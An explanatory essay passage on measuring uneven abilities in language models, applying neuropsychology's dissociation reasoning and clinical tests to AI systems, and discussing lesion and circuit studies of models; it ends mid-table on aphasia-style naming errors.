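level = −log_B(share who would succeed)

B is the base of the logarithm. If it is 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. Nobody can test a sample of the whole world on thousands of items, so the paper uses a language model to help estimate the share of people who can solve each one. This gives the levels a clearer meaning, but it relies on models to estimate what people find difficult, and they have not been very good at that with exam questions.

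The published results are also dated, since all 15 models came out before the March 2025 preprint. The collection has very few good items at level 5 or above, so stronger models would get most of the items right, and their estimated abilities would depend heavily on the shape of the curve beyond level 5. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues fix that shape partly by assuming every model fails at level 20.

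### Measuring unevenness against human scores

An ability profile can also show how a model compares with people. Morris and colleagues first convert each score into a distance from the human average:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) ÷ σ_i, cut off at −C and C

Here x_i is the model's score on task i, μ_i is the average human score, and σ_i is the standard deviation of human scores. The limit C, which is 3 in their example, stops a single extreme score from dominating. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z-scores over the N tasks:

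J = √((1 ÷ N) × Σ(z_i − z̄)²)

The mean z-score, z̄, measures how high the profile is, and J measures how uneven it is. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8) | | | |
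| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini improved much more on the visual puzzles than on mathematics. Morris and colleagues use this example to illustrate the method, not to judge the two models. That is wise, because the result depends heavily on the tests and the people chosen for comparison.

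The human averages come from very different groups. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME average as an expert one, since the contest attracts strong mathematics students, but they compare the visual puzzle scores with those of ordinary people. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 2, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would rise to 2.01 and 1.26 without any change in their answers.

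Adding a task can change the index even more. If a third test put Gemini 3 Pro 3 standard deviations below people at counting overlapping objects, its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19. A developer who wanted its model to look smooth could leave that test out.

The index can also be above zero for a model that never makes a mistake. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but 1.57 above it on the visual puzzles, so a model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47. This unevenness comes entirely from the tests, and it will matter more as leading models approach perfect scores.

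A lower value of the index J is not always better, since a model that trails people by the same margin on every task scores zero. The index therefore needs to appear alongside the average. J also does not show which ability is weak, so we need the separate scores to learn anything about the cause of an error.

### Do human categories fit language models?

Morris and colleagues discuss several ways to choose the tasks. One is to use practical skills, such as writing and programming, and another is to look at what people use models for. A third is to borrow the categories that psychologists use for human abilities. These categories are few enough to show on one chart and are based on a century of research on people.

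Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took this last approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They scored models on ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities, and gave each domain a tenth of the total. The total measures a model's average level, unlike the jaggedness index, which measures unevenness. A model with no long-term memory could still score 90%, so the total can hide a weakness that would make the model useless for some jobs, though the ten separate scores would reveal it.

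Morris and colleagues warn that human categories can lead researchers to overlook skills that people don't have. They also point out that nobody has established whether a model's score in a cognitive domain predicts how well it does practical work. In a preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues drop the human categories of working memory and processing speed because they argue that these are useful for describing people but reveal little about AI systems.

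Even a good set of categories is only useful if researchers test every category. Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers on language models into 14 domains based on human cognition. About 22% of the papers directly studied the meaning of language and 21% studied reasoning, but six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. A profile built from existing tests would be detailed for some abilities and almost empty for others, and an error might come from an ability that hardly anyone has measured.

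The links between abilities may also differ between models and people. Fang and colleagues arrange their domains in layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom. They suggest, for example, that moral reasoning builds on understanding what other people believe and intend, because we judge an accident differently from a deliberate act. If a model made a moral error, this link would be a reason to check its understanding of intentions first. But Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the links, and the evidence for them comes from people. If a model judged accidents and deliberate acts correctly but could not otherwise work out what people intended, that would be evidence against the link in that model.

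## What follows when one ability fails and another is spared?

A dissociation occurs when one ability fails while another is spared. A model would show one if it judged accidents and deliberate acts correctly but could not otherwise tell what people intended. Neuropsychologists have long used dissociations in people with brain damage to work out which mental abilities depend on which others. A language model that contributes to research mathematics but miscounts mugs shows a somewhat similar pattern. However, part of the neuropsychologists' reasoning relies on assumptions about human brains that don't hold when we compare two language models.

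### Two patients with opposite memory problems

The surgeon William Scoville treated Henry Molaison, known as HM, for severe epilepsy by removing part of the temporal lobe on each side of his brain. The seizures eased, but HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events. Yet tests showed no problem with his reasoning or perception, according to *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*, and *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* reports that he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. He could also repeat six digits in order and five in reverse.

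In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Davies describes how the dominant theory of the 1960s explained this pattern. The theory held that new information first entered a short-term store and could reach long-term memory only from there. On this account, HM had lost something that long-term memory needs and short-term memory doesn't. The theory also implied that anyone with a damaged short-term store would be bad at forming long-term memories.

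In 1969 Warrington and Shallice described KF, a patient who, after a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits he had just heard. He also did badly with letters and words, yet he learned pairs of words as well as healthy people do. When Warrington first suggested this combination, Shallice told her it was "theoretically impossible". The case persuaded many researchers that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that KF had lost. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) also took it as strong evidence that this store is not the main workspace for other mental tasks.

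KF was the main evidence against the old theory, since HM's problems were consistent with it. But if KF had been the only patient, someone could have replied that repeating digits is harder than learning pairs of words, and that a single weakened memory system fails at the harder task first. HM makes that reply implausible, because he could repeat digits but could not learn pairs of words.

### Why one dissociation may not be enough

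Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

Karl Lashley reported that rats that lost more than 15% of their cortex, from any part, had serious trouble with a complex maze they had learned. Rats that lost as much as 50% still had no trouble with a simpler maze. A rat that lost 30% would therefore struggle with the complex maze but not the simpler one, although it relied on the same tissue for both.

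Hans-Lukas Teuber raised this problem in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes made it hard to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This might mean that those lobes deal with sight in particular, or only that sight is more easily disrupted. Teuber therefore asked for a second case, in which damage elsewhere impaired touch but spared sight. This should not happen if sight is simply the more fragile ability. He called the two cases together a double dissociation.

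When two abilities fail together, that is also weak evidence that they depend on the same part of the brain. They may depend on separate parts that are so close together that one injury usually destroys both.

### How one resource can imitate a double dissociation

Shallice showed in 1988 that even two opposite dissociations can have a single cause. Suppose that two models take the same two tests:

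| Invented model | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 40 |

Model A is better at task I than at task II, and model B is better at task II than at task I. That looks like a double dissociation, but A beats B on both tasks. Perhaps both tasks depend on one resource, such as the amount of computation a model can do before it answers, and A has more of it:

| Amount of the resource | Task I | Task II |
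|---|---|---|
| 2 units (model B) | 20 | 40 |
| 5 units | 55 | 55 |
| 8 units (model A) | 90 | 70 |

Extra units of a resource raise the score on task I much more than the score on task II, so a model with little of the resource does better on task II and a model with plenty does better on task I. Shallice called a dissociation that arises this way a resource artefact.

Now suppose the scores are these:

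| Invented model | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 80 |

A beats B on task I, so A must have more of the resource. But B beats A on task II, so B must have more, which is a contradiction. In symbols, let r be the amount of the resource and let f and g be the scores that it produces on the two tasks. If extra resource never lowers a score, then:

f(r_A) > f(r_B) implies r_A > r_B, which implies g(r_A) ≥ g(r_B)

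The scores of 40 and 80 don't satisfy the last inequality. Each model therefore has to beat the other on one of the tasks, a pattern called a crossover, and not just have a different best task.

On Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, people and models scored almost the same on pictures, and the models scored higher on mathematics and rules. These averages contain no real crossover, because people had no clear lead on either kind of question. They are easy to mistake for one because people did better on pictures than on mathematics and rules, while the models did the reverse.

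### What a crossover doesn't rule out

A crossover is evidence against a single shared resource, but it doesn't show that each task has its own system. Suppose both tasks use two components, M and N. Task I depends 70% on M and 30% on N, and task II depends 30% on M and 70% on N. A patient who loses half of M scores 65 on task I and 85 on task II. A patient who loses half of N scores 85 on task I and 65 on task II. The scores cross over even though both tasks use both components.

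Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares this to two athletes with blisters. One can't throw the javelin but can still put the shot, and the other has the opposite problem. Both events use nearly the whole body, but they press on slightly different parts of the hand. Chater adds that opposite problems like these can also come from differences in what people fall back on. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard. Someone with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but can't reach the fruit. Similarly, a language model may be able to fall back on writing a program when it has trouble with arithmetic, but not when it has trouble with a picture.

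Even a clear crossover, where each of two people can do what the other can't, may not reflect separate components. Shallice imagines two people with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. Yet the cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous system.

Some patients with brain damage find abstract words harder to read than concrete ones, and others have the reverse problem. One patient read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, while another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied both problems in a small neural network that pronounced 40 written words by first computing their meanings. For every word, one set of connections produced a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of other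 connections refined it. Concrete words had more features of meaning, which made the loop more useful for them, while abstract words relied more on the rough version. Removing 20% of the connections at the start of the first set mainly harmed abstract words, while removing 70% of the connections from the meanings into the loop mainly harmed concrete ones.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that this is partly an argument about what to call a module. The two sets of connections do different jobs, so one could call them modules even though neither is reserved for one kind of word. He also warns that in a very small network a single unit can matter so much that it acts like a module. When he and Chater damaged larger networks at random, the apparent double dissociations disappeared, though regular items still tended to survive longer than irregular ones. Plaut's network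 is therefore good evidence that two kinds of word can dissociate without separate systems, but not that any large network would produce the same result.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation if researchers look at enough cases. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By a strict standard, 126 copies could still handle regular verbs but had lost many irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. Davies puts the probability of a double dissociation in this network at about 1.3 in a million, roughly the chance that two copies picked at random would form one. But researchers write about striking patients rather than picking them at random. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such cases as the tails of an ordinary bell curve.

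### A stricter pattern

Having more of a resource can sometimes make a model perform worse, but the argument against a single resource assumed that it never does. For example, a strong pull towards familiar answers helps a model with the original surgeon riddle and hurts it on an altered version. Two models that differed only in the strength of this pull could each beat the other on one version of the riddle.

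Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking for a reversed association instead. This requires two comparisons. In one, the test taker who does better on task I also does better on task II. In the other, the test taker who does better on task I does worse on task II. Adding a third invented model to the crossover gives an example:

| Invented model | Task I | Task II |
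|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 30 |

No single resource with a consistent effect on each task can produce all six scores. If the resource helped with both tasks, A and B could not each beat the other on one task. If it helped with one task and harmed the other, A could not beat C on both.

A reversed association still doesn't show that each task has its own process. Kadlec and van Rooij found in *Beyond Existence* that the processes don't even have to be independent, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim. Suppose a score is the sum of two processes, p and q, and q always equals −p². As p grows from zero, the score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. The two processes can produce a reversed association even though the first completely determines the second.

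The stricter standard makes a practical difference. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied a closely related test to experiments from nine papers that psychologists had cited as evidence for separate fast and slow kinds of reasoning, and from 28 papers on whether people have two systems for learning categories. Much of the evidence for two kinds of reasoning disappeared, as did most of the evidence for two learning systems.

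### Evidence rather than proof

Some critics concluded that double dissociations show very little, because so many other explanations are available. Davies replies that researchers were inferring the best explanation of the evidence, as scientists do everywhere, and that double dissociations were never supposed to be proofs, although Teuber did once write of "conclusive proof". The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the pattern is if the two tasks have separate systems than if they share one.

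Davies gives an invented example with a brain that has only two regions. If one system handles both tasks, the chance that two patients will show a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two systems, they may be spread through the whole brain, in which case the chance is still 0.001. Or each may have its own region. The chance is then 0.1 if the patients' injuries are in different regions and zero if they are in the same one, which averages 0.05. If both arrangements are equally likely, the overall chance with two systems is:

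(0.001 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.0255

The double dissociation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. If scans show that the injuries are in different regions, the figure rises to 50.5. The same kind of likelihood ratio measures how much an error should change our view of a model. A double dissociation may still not settle the matter if other evidence strongly favours one system.

In the debate about short-term memory, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025), in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, compared nine patients who had poor short-term memory with one patient, HS, who had trouble with words. HS could name only 10 of 20 pictures, while each of the others named at least 18. But HS correctly repeated 39 of 60 lists of digits, while the others averaged 24. Healthy people averaged 55, so HS's memory was not normal,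 but a crossover doesn't require normal memory. The evidence is weaker because the best of the nine repeated 35 lists, which is not reliably worse than HS's score.

Steve Majerus, Nelson Cowan and Klaus Oberauer disagreed, arguing that short-term memory could still depend on stored knowledge of language, because not every language problem should make it harder to repeat a list. Bormann (2026), in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, answered that if they were right, HS should have done worse than the others, because HS had severe problems at several stages of word processing. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, wonders whether the two sides are partly describing the same thing in different terms, and suggests simulating the injuries in computer models of the rival theories. HM's side of the original pair is also less clear than it once seemed.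 *A cognitive nose?* cites recent work that found some loss of working memory in patients with damage in the same part of the brain, though milder than their loss of long-term memory.

### Two language models are not two patients

Davies sets out three assumptions that researchers make when they use brain damage to draw conclusions about healthy minds. They assume that the mind has components that are at least partly independent, that damage can weaken or remove these components but can't add new ones, and that all healthy people have the same basic arrangement of components. These assumptions let researchers treat HM and KF as two damaged copies of the same system.

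Two language models from different companies are not damaged copies of anything. They learned from different material, they may differ in size and design, and neither was ever an intact version of the other. A model that can't count overlapping mugs may never have learned to, so there may be no missing part to look for. (Researchers can come closer to the situation of patients by damaging copies of a single model.)

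In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained versions of a small network to form past tenses under three conditions. In the first, the network had all its connections and good examples. In the second, it had lost 80% of its connections before training began. In the third, it had all its connections, but the regular ending, as in "liked", was missing from its examples 60% of the time, to imitate a child who often fails to hear it.

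| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| All connections, good examples | 100% | 100% |
| Few connections | 75% | 22% |
| Ending often missing from examples | 38% | 97% |

The last two rows form a crossover. Adding the first row gives a reversed association, because the intact network scores higher than the one with few connections on both kinds of verb. Yet each network used a single system for all verbs, with no separate parts for regular and irregular ones. Two separate influences produced the pattern of scores: the number of connections and the quality of the examples.

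Crossovers between language models support the same limited conclusion. If model A beats model B at operating software but loses to it at advanced mathematics, a single quantity that affects both tasks in the same way, such as size or general ability, cannot fully explain the difference between them. Model A's developer may have trained it more on software. Epoch AI offered much the same explanation for the unusual profile of Anthropic's models. The crossover doesn't show whether either model has separate parts for software and mathematics.

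In the chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues analysed, students did far better than chatbots on an item about diagrams and far worse on one about concentrations, so we can't describe the chatbots as simply stronger or weaker than the students at chemistry. This kind of conclusion requires large differences, and whoever reports them should say how many comparisons they made. Anyone who searches dozens of models and a hundred benchmarks will find some cases where two models swap places by chance, especially among leading models with similar scores.

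Dissociations can also refute claims that one ability requires another, even when systems don't share a design. The patient KF was evidence against the theory that information must pass through one particular store to reach long-term memory. To apply that result to healthy people, researchers had to assume that KF's brain had once been organised like everyone else's. Testing a claim about every possible system, such as "nothing can do research mathematics unless it can count the objects in a picture", doesn't require that assumption. A single model that can do research mathematics but can't count the objects in a picture would refute it.

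### Research mathematics without a child's skill

GPT-6.2 Astra is not generally bad at easy tasks, so any dissociation it shows would involve the few items it repeatedly fails. Suppose one of these items is to count overlapping mugs in a picture, and the model also fails on other pictures of the same kind.

If a model supplied the main ideas for a new algorithm but couldn't count mugs, that would show that the first ability doesn't depend on the second. We expect a mathematician to count mugs correctly partly because people learn to count long before they learn to prove theorems. A model need not have learned these skills in that order, so its failure to count mugs is little reason to doubt its mathematics.

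Suppose a model can solve mathematics problems but miscounts the mugs in a picture. It may have misread the picture, so the error doesn't show that the model has separate parts for mathematics and counting, or even that it has trouble counting. Before neuropsychologists diagnose a patient with poor short-term memory, they check that the patient can hear, understand and say the words used in the test. The equivalent check here would be to describe each mug's position in writing. If the model then counts correctly, the fault lies in how it reads the picture.

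With patients, the usual alternative explanation for a single dissociation is that the failed task is harder. The failed task here could also be harder for the model, even though people find it easier. Bullinaria found that networks usually learn regular items sooner than irregular ones and keep them longer after damage. This order reversed when the irregular items appeared 20 times as often in training. How hard a task is for a network depends partly on how much it has trained on similar material, and a language model may have trained much more on written mathematics than on pictures of overlapping objects.

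Saying that counting mugs is harder for the model explains nothing, though, if the only evidence is that the model failed. The explanation has to predict something else. If both tasks drew on one resource and counting the mugs needed more of it, every model that could count them would also have enough for research mathematics, which is very unlikely. Even the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually got the easy items right, so some small models can probably count mugs that a leading model miscounts. If one of them did so reliably but failed at research mathematics, the two models would form a crossover, which a single resource that helps with both tasks could not explain.

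An ordinary adult can count the mugs but can't do the mathematics, and the leading model shows the opposite pattern. No single scale of ability that works the same way for people and models can account for this crossover. Calling the model less intelligent than a child because of the mugs, or more intelligent than most adults because of the algorithm, assumes such a scale.

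## What have tests for patients and deliberate damage shown about models?

Neuropsychologists give patients tests and relate the results to the damage in their brains. Researchers have given language models clinical tests too, and have deliberately damaged copies of models, which would be unethical to do to people. Such damage can in principle show whether two abilities inside one model depend on the same parts, which test scores alone can't show.

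### Can a chatbot fail a dementia test?

In 2024 Roy Dayan and colleagues gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for early dementia, and published the results in the light-hearted Christmas issue of the *BMJ*. A score of at least 26 out of 30 usually counts as normal. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All five did badly on tasks that combine vision with planning, such as drawing a clock.

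The threshold of 26 is useful for people because most healthy adults score above it and most people with early dementia score below it, so a lower score suggests that a person has declined. A low score does not suggest this about a chatbot, because the chatbot was never any better. This is also true of older versions, which tended to score lower, as older patients do. Six of the 30 points are for knowing the date and the place, which somebody has to supply to a chatbot. A useful threshold for models would have to come from data on models, such as the score below which they start to misread medical scans.

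In a more informative comparison in 2025, Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave three leading models of 2024 a set of 51 visual tests and compared each result with the scores of healthy adults, without combining the results into a diagnosis. The models recognised ordinary objects well but did badly on many simpler visual judgements, at levels that would count as clinically significant in a person. A system can evidently recognise objects without being good at those simpler judgements. The models are old, but the weakness has partly lasted. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues attributed most errors on their easy items to visual perception.

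### Three clinical tests in words and pictures

Haznitrama and colleagues, whose analysis of 156 models found one dominant factor, also built a benchmark called NeuroCognition from three tests that clinicians use. They gave it to ten models from 2025 and to small groups of young adults.

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test taker works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and supplies the missing piece. The picture version uses shapes, and for the text version the researchers generated grids of letters, digits and symbols. For instance, the number of vowels might rise from one column to the next.

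The second test, Spatial Working Memory, hides a token in one of several boxes. The test taker opens one box at a time until the token turns up, and it then moves to a box that has not held it before. The easy version has 8 boxes and one token, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two tokens. The score is:

score = (tokens found ÷ tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

Someone who finds six of eight tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Avoidable errors include reopening a box known to be empty and naming a box that doesn't exist.

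In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test taker matches cards by shape, colour or number and has to infer from feedback which rule applies. The rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row.

Models have no access to earlier moves unless the input includes them, so the researchers supplied the full record at every turn. The memory test then requires little memory and mainly measures how well the test-taker uses the record. Eleven people took the box and card tests both with and without the record. With it, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, close to perfect, on the box test and from 0.78 to 0.84 on the card test. The adapted box test is therefore very easy for healthy people and no longer measures everything a clinician would use it to measure.

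These are the results on the box test for people who could see the record and for five of the ten models:

| | Easy, text | Hard, text | Easy, picture | Hard, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.63 | under 0.01 |
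| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

With text, nine of the ten models got perfect scores on the easy version, and five beat the people on the hard one. With pictures, six of the ten scored below 0.05 on the easy version. The people did about equally well with text and pictures.

The models did best on the card test, where more of them reached the human range. When weaker models failed the picture version, they had usually found the right rule but then drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out.

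### Misreading the test or failing the task

A model can score near zero on a memory test because it misreads the material or fails to give a usable answer. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore separated these errors from errors in the ability being tested. On the easy picture version of the box test, Grok 4.1 Fast named a box that didn't exist in about 51 of its 64 guesses. GLM 4.6V gave no readable answer in about 63 of 64 turns, so its score of zero is no evidence about its working memory. The stronger models more often made errors in the ability being tested, such as reopening an empty box.

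The answer format may be part of the problem. In the picture versions, people had to type a column and a row, counting from zero, while in the text version they typed a single box number. If the models had the same instructions, the picture versions changed the form of the answer as well as the question. Grok 4.1 Fast still named a missing box in about 40 of 54 guesses when text accompanied the picture, but never did so with text alone, which suggests that the coordinates were as much a problem as the model's vision. GPT-5, by contrast, probably failed to read the state of the game from the picture, since adding text to the hard picture version raised its score from 0.63 to 0.99.

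Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to use information they already have. The claim about people is well supported, since they improved when they could see the record and blamed their own errors on forgetting. The claim about models is too general, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no avoidable errors on the hard text version, which requires the same updating.

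GPT-5 did better than people on the text matrices but worse on the picture matrices. It solved 54% of the multiple-choice text items, compared with 43% for the nine people who tried them, and about 28% of the picture items, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and the text items use different rules from the pictures. How well a model did on pictures also depended on the task. Qwen3-VL was the best of the ten models on the picture matrices, at about 49%, but scored only 0.03 on the easy picture version of the boxes, where GPT-5 scored 0.93.

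Repeated runs gave very different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs on the easy picture boxes, with a standard deviation of 0.38, and averaged higher on the harder version. Claude Sonnet 4 varied even more. The token positions were new in each run, so luck could explain some of the variation, but people who repeated the test were fairly consistent. A clinician who relied on one session with either model could easily have reached the wrong diagnosis.

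The order of difficulty also differed between people and most of the models. Across the ten versions of the box and card tests, two people typically agreed about which were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about that well, at 0.72 and 0.79. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative.

Models with higher average scores on NeuroCognition tended to do better on 11 standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.86. But this is based on only ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. Scores on the picture matrices alone had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09).

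### Language and thought

Clinical tests compare a model's behaviour with that of people. Researchers have also studied whether a model is divided internally as the human brain is. This work starts from the distinction that Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) draw between formal and functional linguistic ability in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Formal ability is getting the form of language right, such as writing "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional ability is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

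The distinction is based on two kinds of evidence about the brain. Brain scans show that a network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or listen to music. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect.

If the two abilities are separate, we should not judge one by the other. Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that a fluent system must think well, or that a system which reasons badly must be a poor model of language. They argued that models had nearly mastered formal English but that their functional ability remained patchy. The claim about functional ability is now out of date, as leading models contribute to research mathematics, but fluent writing is still no evidence of good reasoning.

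Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, dispute both parts of the argument. They report that ChatGPT was inconsistent at spotting agreement errors and justified its judgments with explanations that no speaker would give. This is weak evidence about its grammar because, as Hu and Levy showed, asking a model to judge a sentence tests more than grammar. When researchers compared probabilities directly, small open models from 2024 gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 92% to 98% of cases.

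Leivada and colleagues' objection about the brain is better. They argue that language and thought can use different mechanisms without having developed separately. A chess player who can still play after losing language doesn't need language to play, but may have needed it to learn. Other critics think the research relies too heavily on brain scans, or doubt that formal and functional uses of language can be separated at all.

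The brain evidence can't show how a language model works, whoever is right about people. A model learns arithmetic and grammar from the same text, by the same method, and may or may not use different parts of its network for them.

### Looking for separate parts inside a model

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of three small models given ordinary text in five languages, questions with numerical answers, and sums such as "3*1−2=?". A simple classifier could use this activity to tell language from arithmetic with 100% accuracy at every layer after the input, even when the sums were spelled out in words.

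The same method also perfectly separated spelled-out sums from sums in digits, so this result may not reflect a clean separation between language and arithmetic. Word problems formed another cluster, and the classifier put them all on the language side. A model may therefore add 44, 58 and 88 in a story about kiwis differently from how it adds the bare numbers. Or the classifier may be detecting differences in form that have little to do with how the model calculates. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed activity, and write that to show two abilities are separate, researchers would need to damage one and leave the other intact.

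In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues deliberately damaged language models using a method borrowed from brain scanning. They identified the units in each network that responded most differently to sentences and to lists of made-up words, then set those units to zero. This significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). The activity of these units also predicted brain recordings better than the activity of randomly chosen units.

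Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give a less interesting explanation for the impairment. Some units in a network have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for the biggest differences in activity is likely to select these units, whatever they do. Even rounding their values can ruin a model, so setting them to zero could harm everything it does. Comparing the damage with that from disabling random units doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because a random sample will contain few of these outliers. A better check is to test whether abilities that should not depend on the disabled units survive.

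Hanna and colleagues used a gentler method that also tests whether the parts they found are enough to do the task. A circuit is a small set of connections that can do a task on its own. To find the circuit for verb agreement, they gave a model "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are". They then replaced the signals on all connections outside the candidate circuit with signals from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is carrying the information that matters. They measured how much of the original preference survived:

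F = (m_C − m_0) ÷ (m − m_0)

Here m is the full model's preference for the right answer, m_0 is its preference when every signal comes from the other sentence, and m_C is its preference when only the circuit keeps its original signals. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.6, then F is (0.6 + 0.6) ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 86%. They looked for the smallest circuit with an F of at least 85%.

They did this in five models for five formal tasks, such as agreement and forming plurals of invented words, and five functional ones, such as naming capitals and tracking which object is in which box. Circuits typically contained about 1% to 3% of a model's connections. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number of distinct connections across the two. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 would score 20 ÷ 180, or about 0.11.

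| Pair of tasks | Median overlap of circuits | Median share of one task that the other's circuit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 11% |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 14% |
| One of each | 0.11 | 1% or 5%, depending on direction |

Formal tasks shared hardly more connections with each other than with functional tasks, so these models have no single region for grammar like the one that brain researchers describe. Closely related grammatical skills may share more, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports for kinds of agreement. The last column gives some support to a division between formal and functional tasks, since a circuit for one formal task could do a little of another formal task and almost nothing of a functional one. The division was clearer when the researchers looked at individual units instead of connections.

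Every circuit also included the same components, called multilayer perceptrons, throughout the model's depth. Abilities in these models therefore depend partly on shared components and partly on separate connections. Damage to the shared components could harm many abilities at once, while a fault in one small circuit might affect a single task.

The method can find a circuit only for a task that the model does well, because a task it can't do may have no circuit. The results therefore describe how models with 2 to 8 billion parameters are organised to do tasks they succeed at, but don't explain why a model fails.

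### Damaging a model that names pictures

Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke. Researchers can use it to compare damaged models with patients item by item. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used about 165,000 responses from 88 patients who had named the same 175 pictures over repeated sessions.

In the leading theory, people name a picture in two stages. They first choose a word by its meaning, then assemble its sounds. A patient who calls a cat a "dog" has gone wrong at the first stage, and one who says "mat" has probably gone wrong at the second. Earlier computer models of naming had the two stages built in, so they could not provide independent evidence that the stages exist.

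Yang and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. It was not designed to imitate human naming, and it produces written tokens without assembling sounds. The researchers predicted that, once damaged, the model would make meaning-based errors on the same pictures as patients but would not match their sound-based errors.

They damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time by multiplying the connection weights of some units by random numbers:

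new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)

Here ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is drastic, since even the smallest standard deviation reverses the sign of nearly one in five of the affected weights. The researchers varied the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise, and repeated everything with 50 sets of random numbers. In total, they tested the model's picture naming about 37 million times.

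For each picture and each type of response, they compared how often patients and the damaged model gave it:

| Response to a picture of a cat | Match predicted? | Rank correlation over 175 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | yes | 0.50 |
| an unrelated word | yes | 0.44 |
| no answer | uncertain | 0.42 |
| a word close in meaning and sound, such as "rat" | yes | 0.41 |
| a made-up word that sounds similar | uncertain | 0.35 |
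| a word close in meaning, such as "dog" | yes | 0.32 |
| a word close only in sound, such as "mat" | no | 0.11 |
| a made-up word that sounds different | no | 0.08 |

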